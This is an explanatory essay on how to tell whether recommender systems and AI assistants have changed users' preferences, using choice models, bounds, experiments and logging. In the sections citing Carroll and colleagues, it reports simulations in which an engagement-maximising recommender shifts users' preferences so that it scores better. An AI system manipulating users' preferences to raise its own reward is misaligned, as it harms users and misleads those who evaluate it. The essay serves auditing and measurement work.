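# Measuring people's preferences when an AI system has already shaped their choices

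## What a choice reveals, and where the AI system enters it

Recommender systems select which articles, videos, posts or products each user of a platform sees. AI assistants do much the same in conversation when they suggest options, describe them, and sometimes pick one on the user's behalf. Both rely on estimates of what people prefer, and most of the evidence for those estimates is a record of what people did with the options the system presented. Anyone who wants to know whether the system has changed its users' preferences usually has to start from that same record.

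The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference roughly as a person's comparative evaluation, such as Ann's preference for tea over coffee. Here, researchers want to measure the *latent preference*, a person's disposition to favour some things over others. Because they can't observe it directly, they either infer it from choices, which gives a *revealed preference*, or rely on the person's own report in a rating, survey answer or instruction, which is a *stated preference*.

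A hypothetical reading app shows a user a page of ten stories on each visit, and the user opens one. In January, 30% of users open a politics story, and in June 60% do. This is an *apparent change*, a difference over time in choices or answers whose cause nobody has yet established.

Auditors need to know the cause because they have to say whether a system changes its users' preferences or only serves them. Designers need to know it too. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system optimised for long-term engagement has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. A designer who wants to remove that incentive must first be able to estimate the change in preferences.

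### Revealed and stated preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. The appeal is that nobody has to trust anyone's account of their own mind.

But the simple rule soon gives wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket and goes without. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. By the simple rule, each option is then at least as good as the other, so Erna is indifferent between an apple and no apple, although only politeness kept her from taking it the first time. Beliefs cause a similar problem. A student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks it will lead to, so two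 students with the same goals can choose differently because one of them has the facts wrong. Most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's view, and they still treat a choice as evidence of an underlying preference.

The alternative to observing choices is to ask people what they prefer. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train describe stated-preference methods as "just asking" about tastes, valuations or intended choices, and note that these methods are controversial in economics, especially for goods that have no market. An answer is distinct from the preference itself, whether it is treated as an introspective report or as another piece of behaviour. The value of a report depends on how well people know their own minds, while an answer treated as behaviour has the same problems as a choice.

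### The ingredients of a choice

It helps to write down what goes into a choice:

choice = f(latent preference, menu, presentation, beliefs, noise)

The *menu* is the set of options the person can choose from. *Presentation*, which economists call the "frame", is how those options appear, including their order, labels, defaults and any predicted ratings shown next to them. *Beliefs* are what the person takes to be true about the options and their consequences. *Noise* is whatever else varies from one occasion to the next, such as hurry, distraction or a mistaken tap. The AI system's *policy* is its rule for deciding what to show or say to whom, and it can affect every ingredient of the choice.

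| Ingredient | What a recommender or assistant can do | How this alone could lift 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Latent preference | Shift it, through months of exposure or argument | Users come to favour politics stories |
| Menu | Set it outright | The page carries twice as many politics stories |
| Presentation | Set it outright | Politics stories move to the top or gain a "picked for you" label |
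| Beliefs | Inform or mislead, through what it shows, summarises or answers | Users come to think a coming vote will affect their rent |
| Noise | Raise or lower it, by hurrying the user or cluttering the page | Users who always leaned towards politics stop opening other stories by accident |

Only the first row describes a change of preference. The beliefs row also covers the subtler case of a reader who had never tried politics stories and finds out that she likes them.

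The 60% is also an average over people, so it may have causes that no single user's choice would show. Football fans may have left the app in spring, or the app may have got better at guessing what users like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary campaign that pushes one category of content can lead to such an improvement. The campaign produces data the system would not otherwise have had, and engagement can stay higher after it ends because the new policy better matches preferences that users already held. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows that raw choice shares mislead when a platform assigns menus according to taste. An election can also make people keener on politics whether or not they have ever opened the app, which would be a real change of preference that the system did not cause.

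All of this is familiar to people who estimate demand for a living. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that an estimate of user preferences has to account for how the recommendations influenced what people watched.

A survey answer has the same structure:

answer = g(latent preference, response options, wording and order, beliefs, noise)

In a survey, the response options correspond to the menu, and the wording, question order and scale labels correspond to the presentation. Suppose the app's owner asks users in June to rate how much they care about political news from one to five. The recommender did not write the question, but it supplied much of the political news that respondents have in mind when they answer, and it may have shaped their political beliefs. An assistant can have more influence, because it may ask the question itself, choose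 the wording and offer to draft the reply. So a survey is an independent check on a system only to the extent that the system has not influenced the survey or what respondents have in mind and believe when they answer it.

### From preferences to percentages

To infer preferences from choices, an analyst needs a *choice model*, an assumed formula that gives the probability of each choice based on preferences, menu, presentation and beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call an assumption of this kind almost a necessity. Preferences and the way they turn into behaviour are both hidden, and learning both from behaviour alone seems too hard.

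The usual formula is the logit. As *Logit* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, sets it up, the value a person gets from option j has two parts, U_j = V_j + ε_j. The researcher can specify V_j up to some unknown parameters, and treats ε_j as random. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular distribution (the extreme value distribution), and the person takes the option with the highest total, then

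P(j) = e^(V_j) / Σ_k e^(V_k)

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. Each option has a weight, e^V, and its probability is its share of the total weight.

Suppose the reading app's January page has three politics stories and seven others, and users value all ten equally, at V = 0. Every weight is then 1, so the chance that a user opens a politics story is 3/10, or 30%.

The share could reach 60% in June in two ways. In the first, the page stays the same and politics stories become more attractive, with value v. The share is 3e^v / (3e^v + 7), which equals 0.6 when e^v = 3.5, so v is about 1.25. In the second, v stays at zero and the page has six politics stories and four others, so the share is 6/10. A combination of the two also works. With four politics stories and six others, v needs to rise only to about 0.81.

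An analyst who has only the two percentages cannot tell which of these histories occurred, but could with a log of the pages, provided the formula is right. Even with the log, a "picked for you" label that adds 1.25 to the value of every politics story would produce exactly the same numbers as a change in taste, because both are added into V. To separate them, the analyst needs cases without the label.

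Under the logit, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. Three extra politics stories therefore count as three separate options, even if they all report the same speech. Real readers would probably treat near-copies more like one story. In that case, doubling the politics stories alone would have produced less than 60%, and an analyst who trusted the logit would attribute the whole rise to the menu and miss a real shift in taste.

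Noise is also hard to separate from preference in the formula. Carroll and colleagues multiply each option's value by a factor β, and a larger β means less random choice. Choices depend only on the product, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. In their simulation, they deliberately let β vary so that people with certain preferences chose more predictably, and a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

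An analyst can partly guard against a bad formula by checking how well it predicts held-out choices in real data. In the same simulations, a choice model closer to the truth also predicted held-out choices better. But different preferences can imply the same choices, and then the predictions are equally accurate and the preferences the analyst infers depend on the assumed formula.

### The course of events nobody saw

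Even if the analyst has dealt with those problems and knows that users' latent preference for politics rose between January and June, the app may not have caused the rise. An election during that period could have caused it instead.

The app's effect is a difference between two Junes:

effect = preference in June under the app's policy − preference in June under the baseline

The *baseline* is the alternative policy, or the absence of any system, with which the deployed system is compared. The *counterfactual preference* is the preference the same person would have had under the baseline. It cannot be observed, because each user lives through only one of the two histories. If the election alone would have raised interest by as much as it rose among the app's users, the app's effect is zero, however much interest has changed since January. If a preference has not changed since January, the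 app may have kept it from changing.

Researchers have to choose a baseline. Carroll and colleagues' ideal is a user who can access and process all content, but they settle for a baseline they can simulate, a recommender that picks at random. They call the resulting drift "natural preference shifts". I think "natural" is too strong, since a random feed is still a feed and few people left alone would read at random. For the reading app, the baseline could also be a newest-first page, last year's ranking rule, or no app at all. Each can give a different effect for the same users, so an effect is hard to interpret unless its baseline is reported too.

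Carroll and colleagues applied this comparison to two recommenders in a simulation. One used reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a long-run reward) to maximise engagement over a whole series of visits. The other was short-sighted and looked only at the next choice. The long-run system scored higher by the preferences users had at the time, 7.49 against 5.71. The order reversed when the researchers scored the same kind of choices by the preferences users had started with, with −0.08 for the long-run system and 1.99 for the short-sighted one. The long-run system also scored lower by the preferences users would have had under the random recommender, −1.09 against 2.01. The users were artificial and the setting was built so that shifting their preferences would increase engagement, so the results don't indicate how often this happens on real platforms. But they show that a system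 can look best on engagement because it changed the preferences of the users whose engagement it is scored on.

### Momentary, considered or lasting

The word "preference" has been used for several different things. A user opens an alarming politics story over breakfast. On Sunday, with time to think, she says she would rather read fewer such stories. Her choice and her statement reflect dispositions that show up under different conditions, and neither is a mistake about her preferences.

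Clicks mostly record fast reactions. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that systems trained on behaviour favour these reactions over reflective judgment because they are more frequent and easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, where "preferences" means whatever drives behaviour at that moment.

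Many people care more about the considered preference. A standard philosophical definition describes it as what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there seems to be no easy way to find out what this is. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* makes a related distinction between the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions and the person's actual interests. It lists five factors that can make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. A feed that automatically loads the next story involves at least passive choice.

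Shifts in preference can also be temporary. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to baseline, within a week in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. A researcher who tests someone straight after a session on the app could mistake this kind of shift for a lasting change in the person.

To find out whether a system has changed what its users prefer, it makes sense to measure what they are lastingly inclined to choose under stated conditions. The inclination should still be there when they are tested again weeks later, away from the live feed. One that disappears within hours is closer to a change of mood. Considered preferences need a separate test that gives people time and information, because a system could change what people click on without changing what they prefer on reflection, or the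 reverse.

### The objection that there is nothing there to find

All of this assumes that people carry a disposition around with them. A long line of work in psychology says that often they don't.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that what they construct depends on how they are asked. He illustrates this with an old exchange between three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, with whom Slovic agrees, says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

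His best evidence comes from gambles offered in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet when asked for their minimum selling prices, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists tried to eliminate this result by improving the incentives and checking a list of thirteen possible flaws, but it mostly persisted.

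This also happens outside gambling. Asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would have made that choice. There seems to be no answer to what share of the public prefers the programme that saves more lives until someone picks a method of measuring it.

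Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people do something for a trivial reason, forget the reason, and conclude that they must like it. In one experiment they discuss, participants first said whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number. People with higher numbers then bid more for wine, and their bids for further bottles were consistent with that arbitrary starting point. Ariely and Norton call this "self-herding". They conclude that actions are not a simple measure of what people value, and they also doubt people's reports of their reasons.

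The best reply is that a preference can be a disposition to choose in certain ways without being an entry on a hidden master list. Suppose a researcher shows a sample of users the same kind of test page in January and in June: three politics stories and seven others, in random order and without labels. If 30% open a politics story both times, then however users construct their preferences on the spot, the average result hasn't changed, and the 60% rate in the live app has some other cause. If 45% do so in June, something about the users has changed. This comparison requires only that people respond to a fixed situation in a regular way and that this regularity can change. They don't need to have a ranking in mind before they are asked. Some philosophers hold that a preference just is something of this kind, a state identified by its role in producing behaviour.

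Slovic's own evidence supports the reply. When he and two colleagues analyzed preference reversals, they found that only 10% involved people ranking options in a circle. The other 90% arose because people ranked options differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, so a researcher who uses only one method avoids most of the inconsistency. Slovic also limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgery. Opening a news story is none of these, although choosing wine is also much less important and complex than surgery.

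The reply gives up on a single answer to what people prefer. Choices from a test page can show only a change in those choices, and a survey in the same month might show no change or one in the opposite direction. The January page can't be reused in June because its news would be stale, so whether June's page is "the same kind of page" depends on a judgment about which stories are comparable. A person who opened a politics story in January's test may also remember it in June, which could affect what they choose. And readers' beliefs may change even if the page doesn't, so a different response doesn't necessarily show a different preference.

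Self-herding raises a harder problem because it blurs the line between the ingredients. Suppose the app fills the page with politics in March, a user opens those stories because they are there, and by June she thinks of herself as someone who follows politics. The menu produced this disposition, but by June it would also show up on a neutral page. Under the definitions used here, the system has changed her preference if the disposition lasts and would not have arisen under the baseline. The test page cannot show whether she enjoys politics stories any more than she did in January. Ariely and Norton leave the same question open about the wine. They also grant that people have some sense of how much pleasure different options give, and that with repetition this sense may come to outweigh the memory of past choices, or the memory may get stronger.

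## Separating changed preferences from changed options

The simplest explanation for the rise in the reading app is that the pages changed. As the logit example showed, doubling the number of politics stories on the page is enough to produce all of it, with no change of taste. An analyst who has a log of the pages can check for this by dividing two odds:

relative weight of a politics story = (politics openings / other openings) / (politics stories / other stories)

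The weight is (30/70) / (3/7) = 1 for January and (60/40) / (6/4) = 1 for June, so a politics story was as attractive as any other story in both months. A weight well above 1 in June would have given the analyst a reason to investigate whether preferences had changed.

The check assumes that everyone gets the same kind of page. A personalised feed assigns the politics-heavy page partly by predicting who likes politics, so comparing pages also means comparing people who may already differ in their interest in politics.

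### When the system assigns menus by taste

Wang illustrates the problem with a food delivery platform. Aki sells sushi and Bella Napoli sells pizza, and half the users prefer each. A third restaurant, Chiyo, joins with expensive sushi that nobody orders online. The platform adds Chiyo to the feeds of users it expects to like sushi, and it gets this right nine times in ten. Out of 100 users:

| | See Aki and Bella Napoli | See all three | Total |
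|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi lovers, who order from Aki | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Pizza lovers, who order from Bella Napoli | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Share ordering from Aki | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The two feeds differ because the platform sorted the users before they chose. Seeing Chiyo has no effect on anyone's order, but an analyst who compares the feeds would wrongly conclude that it makes people want Aki. That conclusion would match a well-known effect in psychology, in which a poor option can make a similar but better one look good.

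Suppose that in a second month the platform stops targeting and assigns the two feeds at random. Each feed then gets 25 sushi lovers and 25 pizza lovers, and Aki's share is 50% in both. An analyst who follows only the two-restaurant feed sees demand for sushi rise from 10% to 50%, while one who follows only the longer feed sees it fall from 90% to 50%. Yet nobody's ranking of the restaurants has changed, and Aki got half of all orders in both months.

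The reading app could produce its 30% and 60% in the same way if the auditor looked only at its ordinary page. Suppose 60 of every 100 users prefer reading politics to football. In January the app moves 45 of them and 5 football fans to a special election page. Of the 50 people left on the ordinary page, 15 (30%) open politics. In June the app assigns pages at random, so the ordinary page gets 30 politics readers and 20 football fans, and 60% open politics.

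Wang proves that sorting of this kind can account for any data. The proof constructs an imaginary population with one group for each combination of a menu and a choice in the data. Each group has as many members as there were people who made that choice from that menu. Its members all receive that menu and rank the chosen option above everything else. Everyone therefore picks their favourite option, and their combined choices reproduce the data exactly. So if the analyst knows nothing about how the system assigns menus, no pattern of choices can count against fixed, rational preferences.

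The theorem covers a single set of data in which each person faces one menu. Data collected over time can still reveal a change in preferences. If the same 100 people all see politics and football in both months, and 60 choose politics the first time and 80 the second, then no fixed set of rankings fits both months. The comparison is informative only if the menus overlap enough, and Wang's second result shows how to check whether they do.

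### How much the data can still establish

The quantity Wang wants is the share of people who would choose an option from a given menu if the whole population saw that menu. The data may not single out one value, but they do rule some values out. The values that remain, given the data and the stated assumptions, form a range, and its ends are the *bounds*. Wang assumes only that people choose their favourite from whatever they see. The bounds then come from adding up shares of all users:

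- The lower bound is the share who chose the option from a menu that included everything on the menu in question.
- The upper bound is 100% minus the share who chose one of its rivals on that menu while the option was available.

For the two-restaurant menu, 5% of all users chose Aki from the short feed and 45% chose it from the long one, which also contained Bella Napoli. The lower bound on the share who would choose Aki from this menu is therefore 50%. Another 45% chose Bella Napoli from the short feed and 5% chose it from the long one when they could have had Aki, so the upper bound is also 50%. The share is therefore exactly 50%, although Aki's observed share was 10% among users shown the short feed and 90% among those shown the long one.

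For the three-restaurant menu, only the 45% who chose Aki from the long feed count towards the lower bound, and the upper bound is still 50%. Adding Chiyo therefore cannot have raised Aki's share. The bounds for Chiyo itself are wider, from 0% to 50%, because half the users did not have the option of ordering from it. Nobody who had the option did so, but the data do not show that the others would have turned it down.

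These sums use the number of people who saw each menu as well as the choices they made. Wang points out that platforms usually record those numbers but analysts discard them. Analysts can also use them to measure how strongly the system sorts people. An option's observed share on a menu, divided by the share it would get if the whole population chose from that menu, measures how over-represented its fans are among the people who saw the menu. For Aki on the long feed, this ratio is between 1.8 and 2, which proves targeting without access to the platform's code.

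Bounds on preferences at two dates give bounds on the change between them. Suppose that in January half of the reading app's users see a page with politics and football, and the other half see football and cooking. Of every 100 users, 30 open politics and 20 choose football over it. In June everyone sees politics and football, and the share who open politics rises from 30% to 60%. The share who prefer politics to football is 60% in June, but it could have been anywhere from 30% to 80% in January, because the preferences of the 50 users who weren't shown politics are unknown. The change is therefore between a fall of 20 points and a rise of 30. If the auditor also knows that the app assigned the January pages at random, the 50 users who saw politics are representative of everyone. Since 30 of them chose it, the January share is also 60%, and preferences have not changed on average.

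Changes in preference are even harder to measure when the alternatives change completely. Suppose every user sees politics and football in month one, and 60% choose politics. In month two every user sees politics and cooking, and 80% choose politics. Nobody in month two had to choose between politics and football, so the share who now prefer politics to football could be anything from 0% to 100%. Although politics was chosen 20 points more often, the change in that share could be anywhere from −60 to +40 points, and a larger sample would not narrow the range.

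Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a handbook chapter on methods of this kind, describes how to proceed from here. The researcher first reports what the data establish alone, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range. In this case, each row below combines the data with one assumption:

| Assumption | Share preferring politics to football in month two | Change since month one |
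|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −60 to +40 points |
| Nobody who preferred politics to football has switched | 60% to 100% | 0 to +40 points |
| Everyone likes cooking at least as much as football | 80% to 100% | +20 to +40 points |
| Everyone likes cooking exactly as much as football | 80% | +20 points |

The third row works because anyone who picks politics over cooking, and likes cooking at least as much as football, must also prefer politics to football. The 20-point rise that seemed obvious at first follows only under the last assumption, which is hard to believe of a whole population. Molinari repeats Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. An analyst who reports "+20" has chosen a model for that reason, perhaps without noticing.

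The reading app always has this problem because its stories go out of date. The assumption that a football story in June is about as good an alternative as one in January would be false if a World Cup started in June.

### Getting a single answer from several regions

Wang also gives conditions under which the range shrinks to a single value even though the platform targets its menus. The platform must operate in several markets with different tastes and use the same assignment rule in all of them. The rule may depend on a user's tastes only through the option the platform expects that user to pick from the menu.

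Take the two-restaurant feed again. Let g_A be the probability that someone who would pick Aki from this feed gets to see it, and g_B the same for Bella Napoli. In the first city, 5% of all users saw the feed and ordered from Aki. Dividing 5% by g_A gives the share of the whole city that would choose Aki. The shares for the two restaurants must add up to one in every city. In a second city with different tastes, the observed figures are 6% and 36%, so:

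0.05/g_A + 0.45/g_B = 1

0.06/g_A + 0.36/g_B = 1

The only solution is g_A = 0.1 and g_B = 0.9, which is the platform's true rule. In the second city, 0.06/0.1 = 60% of users would choose Aki from this feed.

Each option on the menu adds an unknown, so the analyst needs at least as many markets as options. Two cities are enough for the short feed, but the long one needs three, and a page of ten stories would need ten unless the analyst groups the stories. Tastes must also differ enough between markets that no equation follows from the others.

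Using months in place of cities to recover each month's tastes from the same equations requires the assignment rule to stay the same from month to month, but recommenders keep updating on what users do. Wang leaves rules that change in this way to future work. It is safer to solve the equations separately for January and June, using regions within each month, because the rule then only has to be the same across regions at a given time. Even this fails if the company is testing different rules in different regions.

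The condition on what the rule may depend on is also hard to meet. Two users might both pick football from a page, though politics is a close second for the first user and the other has no interest in it. A recommender that gives the first user more pages that include politics violates the condition, and there is an obvious commercial reason to design it that way. The equations offer a partial check, since a solution outside the range from 0 to 1 means that at least one assumption is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

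### Options that nobody noticed

Many users never scroll far enough to see every story on the page, though this section has so far counted each one as an option. Suppose the app puts the same politics story on every page in January and June, and 60% of users would open it if they noticed it. If half of those users notice it in January and all of them do in June, the share of all users who open it rises from 30% to 60%, even though the logged menus are identical and nobody's taste has changed.

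Economists call the options a person considers her *consideration set*. Without some assumption about this set, researchers can't infer anything about her preferences from her choices, because she may have picked the only option she noticed. Researchers have tried several such assumptions.

The weakest assumption, used by Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, is that each person considers at least a certain number of options. Someone who considers at least k of n options must choose one of her n − k + 1 favourites. On a page of ten stories, a reader who considers at least eight picks one of her top three. If the minimum is two, we can conclude only that she didn't pick her least favourite.

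They applied the method to the deductibles that households choose for car collision insurance, assuming that each household considers at least three. More than three in four households made choices that made sense only if they had considered some deductibles and not others. The data fitted expected utility theory with low risk aversion, and at least a quarter of households were effectively risk neutral. Earlier studies had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. An analyst who assumes that people considered every option can therefore mistake inattention for a strong preference, and a change in attention for a change in preference.

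*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. Suppose the app removes a football story and a reader then opens the politics story less often. Under that assumption, the removal cannot have reduced how often she opens politics without having noticed football. The lost openings must therefore come from occasions when she noticed both stories and chose politics, which shows that she prefers politics to football.

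The test often gives no answer, because removing a competitor usually makes the remaining options more popular. But a method that draws stronger conclusions can get the ranking badly wrong. In a hypothetical example from Cattaneo and colleagues, a shopper prefers product c to a, and a to b, but her search engine and the size of her screen limit which ones she sees. When all three are available, she buys a 50% of the time. Without b, she buys a only 15% of the time. A popular model of attention fits her choices but ranks c, her favourite, last. The test correctly shows that she prefers a to b, and leaves c unranked.

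However, the test needs repeated choices by one person, or by a group who all share the same ranking. In Wang's delivery data, Aki's share is far lower without Chiyo on the feed, but that difference comes from the platform's sorting, so the data only look like the right kind of evidence. To use the test on a recommender, an auditor would have to remove stories at random.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, show that purchase data alone can't distinguish an overlooked product from a disliked one. If a population that overlooks some products were replaced by one that considers everything but dislikes those products, purchases would be the same at every price and income, as long as what each population considers stays the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires an extra assumption, such as that a large enough subsidy would persuade everyone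 who had noticed the product to buy it. Anyone who still doesn't buy it with that subsidy must then have overlooked it.

Some questions can be answered despite this ambiguity. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that an economist can work out how much a price change hurts consumers without knowing which products they considered, as long as those products stay the same. If people consider fewer products as prices rise, the economist can only put bounds on the harm. When at most 10% of consumers stop considering a product, at least 90% need no more compensation than the largest price rise, but the rest could need any amount.

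Neither solution helps much with a recommender. To tell whether someone's preferences have changed, an auditor must know whether they disliked an option or overlooked it, and a recommender is designed to change what people notice. The auditor therefore needs direct evidence of attention, such as a record of which stories appeared on the screen and for how long. A test page short enough to fit on a phone without scrolling would also help.

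### From simulated users to Netflix

Researchers first studied these problems in simulations, where they could hold preferences fixed. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave each of 100 simulated users a fixed set of tastes and let several recommenders choose what to show them. They use "algorithmic confounding" for the problem that hidden tastes drive both the recommendations and the choices. When they trained a recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When they kept retraining it on the choices it had influenced, users' choices became more alike than their tastes warranted, and the effect grew with each cycle. An observer who saw only the choices might have wrongly concluded that the users' tastes were converging.

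Around the same time, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to infer from a single table of ratings what ratings people would have given without a recommender. They acknowledged that this is impossible without strong assumptions, and they assumed, among other things, that the recommender's influence is limited. They also used the method to score how strongly recommendations had influenced real sets of ratings, including data from Netflix and the film site MovieLens, but those scores depend on the same assumptions. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Chaney and colleagues showed that changed behaviour need not mean changed taste, but they studied invented users, so we can't tell from their results how large the effect is on a real platform.

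*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* models users' tastes separately from the effect of Netflix's recommendations. It covers about 2 million users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025, with roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. In its logit model, a title's value depends on the user's taste, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus varies with where the recommendation appears on the homepage. Taste and the bonus are hard to separate because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to enjoy them. To separate them, the researchers use the fact that the system makes some recommendations at random to learn. Among users who look the same to the system, they treat the remaining differences in recommendations as unrelated to taste.

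They then checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and made a different category of titles more prominent for each group, which made other titles less prominent. The researchers measured how viewing shifted when titles became less visible. These shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions, which accounted for 73% of the variation.

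The main result for present purposes concerns a gap. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no such recommendation. The study divides this gap into three parts:

- *Selection* makes up 51.3%. These users would have been more likely to watch the title anyway.
- *Exposure* makes up 6.8%. This is how much a recommendation raises viewing by an average user.
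- *Targeting* makes up 41.9%. This is the additional effect of a recommendation on the users Netflix picks, compared with its effect on an average user.

Recommending the title accounts for nearly half of the gap, so an analyst who attributed the entire gap to recommendations would overstate their effect by about a factor of two. The part that does come from recommendations requires no change in anyone's taste. In the study's simulations, replacing Netflix's system with random recommendations cut engagement by 16%. A platform that switched from random recommendations to a system like Netflix's would see a large rise in viewing, which analysts could easily mistake for growing enthusiasm.

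The split depends on the model more than the experiment might suggest. The bonus for recommending a given title in a given place is the same for every user, so the targeting figure largely reflects the shape of the logit. If a bonus triples a title's weight, a user with a 1% chance of watching it goes to about 3%, while one with a 10% chance goes to 25%. The same bonus therefore adds about 2 percentage points for the first user and 15 for the second. Real users may also differ in how readily they follow recommendations, which the model leaves out. The experiment tested how viewing shifts between titles and did not test the split directly.

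The study also doesn't separate the effect of past viewing from stable taste. Its model estimates each user's current tastes from everything she has watched. Suppose Netflix puts a dating show at the top of her homepage, she watches it, and a week later she watches another. The first show may have given her a liking for the genre, or she may have liked it already. The model updates its estimate of her tastes either way. The researchers argue that random recommendations help identify the effect of earlier viewing, but they say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the two explanations. Their split therefore measures how recommendations affect what people watch, without establishing whether they change people's tastes.

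### What to log and what to randomise

A platform has an advantage over most people who study choices because it knows everything that went into each recommendation. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the advertising company Criteo, shows how easily teams lose this advantage. In its simulation, a team adds a user characteristic to its recommender, decides a day later that it isn't worth keeping, and trains the next version without it. But the latest data come from the version that used the characteristic, so the new model wrongly attributes some of the characteristic's influence to the recommendations, and the click rate drops.

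When the team trains each day only on the previous day's data, the error disappears after a day. It persists if the company compares two versions and trains both on their pooled data. Training each version on its own data avoids the error but gives each a smaller sample. An auditor of the reading app could make the same mistake. If the app uses location to decide who sees politics stories, and people in the capital both see more of them and like them more, an auditor who leaves out location will attribute some of the effect of taste to the menu.

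For each visit, then, the app should record:

- every story on the page, including those the user didn't open
- which stories appeared on the screen
- the version of the recommender in use, as Chaney and colleagues advised, and any experiment the user was part of
- the user characteristics that the recommender relied on
- the probability with which it chose that page for that user

The last item is the most useful because it lets an analyst correct for the sorting. Suppose the delivery platform had logged each user's probability of getting the two-restaurant feed, which was 0.1 for sushi lovers and 0.9 for pizza lovers. Each of the 5 sushi lovers who saw that feed then counts as 1/0.1 = 10 people, for a total of 50. Each of the 45 pizza lovers counts as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 people, also for a total of 50. The weighted share for Aki is 50%, which is correct, and the calculation doesn't require a second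 city or an assumption about how the rule depends on taste.

The weights fail if some users have no chance of seeing a given menu, because nobody in the data can represent them. They also become unreliable when the chance is tiny, because a few people then represent thousands. The app therefore needs to randomise as well as log. It could set aside a small share of visits, chosen without regard to the user's history, and fill those pages by a fixed rule.

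This doesn't require many users. If 10,000 randomly chosen users see such a page in January, another 10,000 see one in June, and about 30% open politics each time, the margin of error for the change is roughly 1.3 percentage points. In the earlier example, where the app showed politics to only half its users in January, the bounds were 50 points apart regardless of how many users it had. The app could also look for changes in attention by randomly removing one story from some of these pages and measuring how often users open the others.

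The rule for filling the pages has to be the same in both months, and it has to fix the number of politics stories. For example, each page could have three politics stories and seven others, drawn at random within each group. If all ten were drawn at random from the app's whole stock, the pages would tend to have more politics in an election month, because more of the stock is politics then.

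## Separating changed preferences from changed presentation

A test page with a fixed number of politics stories rules out a change in how many the app offers, but the app could still have changed how it shows them. Suppose every user sees one politics story and one football story in January, and again in June. In January neither story has a label, and 30% of users open the politics story. In June the politics story has a "top story" label, and 60% open it. Either the label or a stronger preference for politics could explain the rise.

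To separate changed preferences from changed presentation, the app can remove the label for a randomly chosen half of its users in June. If 30% of that half open politics, as in January, the label accounts for the whole rise. If 60% do, the label makes no difference, and users respond differently from how they did in January. If 45% do, the label accounts for 15 of the 30 points. The half has to be random because an app that labels stories for the users it expects to like them would again be sorting people by taste.

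### Random order on a hotel site

Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed an experiment at the travel site Expedia. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some people searching for hotels its usual ranking, with the most relevant hotels at the top, and showed others a list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, about 31% of them with the random order. A typical results page listed around 30 hotels.

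In the random lists, a hotel's position had nothing to do with its quality, but a hotel in one of the first five positions was still about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below position 20. Position had no detectable effect on whether people booked a hotel once they had clicked on it and seen its details. Roughly 6.7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and the estimated difference in that rate between the top five positions and those below 20 was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of a little over half a point.

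Under Expedia's own ranking, the top hotels also got more bookings per click. But Expedia had put those hotels at the top because people were likely to book them, so those data alone don't show that a high position makes people like a hotel more.

Ursu also tested why position matters. Expedia often reserved the fifth slot for an unnamed hotel's advertisement, which pushed the fifth hotel on the list down to the sixth slot. The order of the hotels stayed the same, so people had no new reason to think less of that hotel, but its click rate was about 2 percentage points lower. She concludes that a hotel in a lower position takes more effort to find and inspect. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92.

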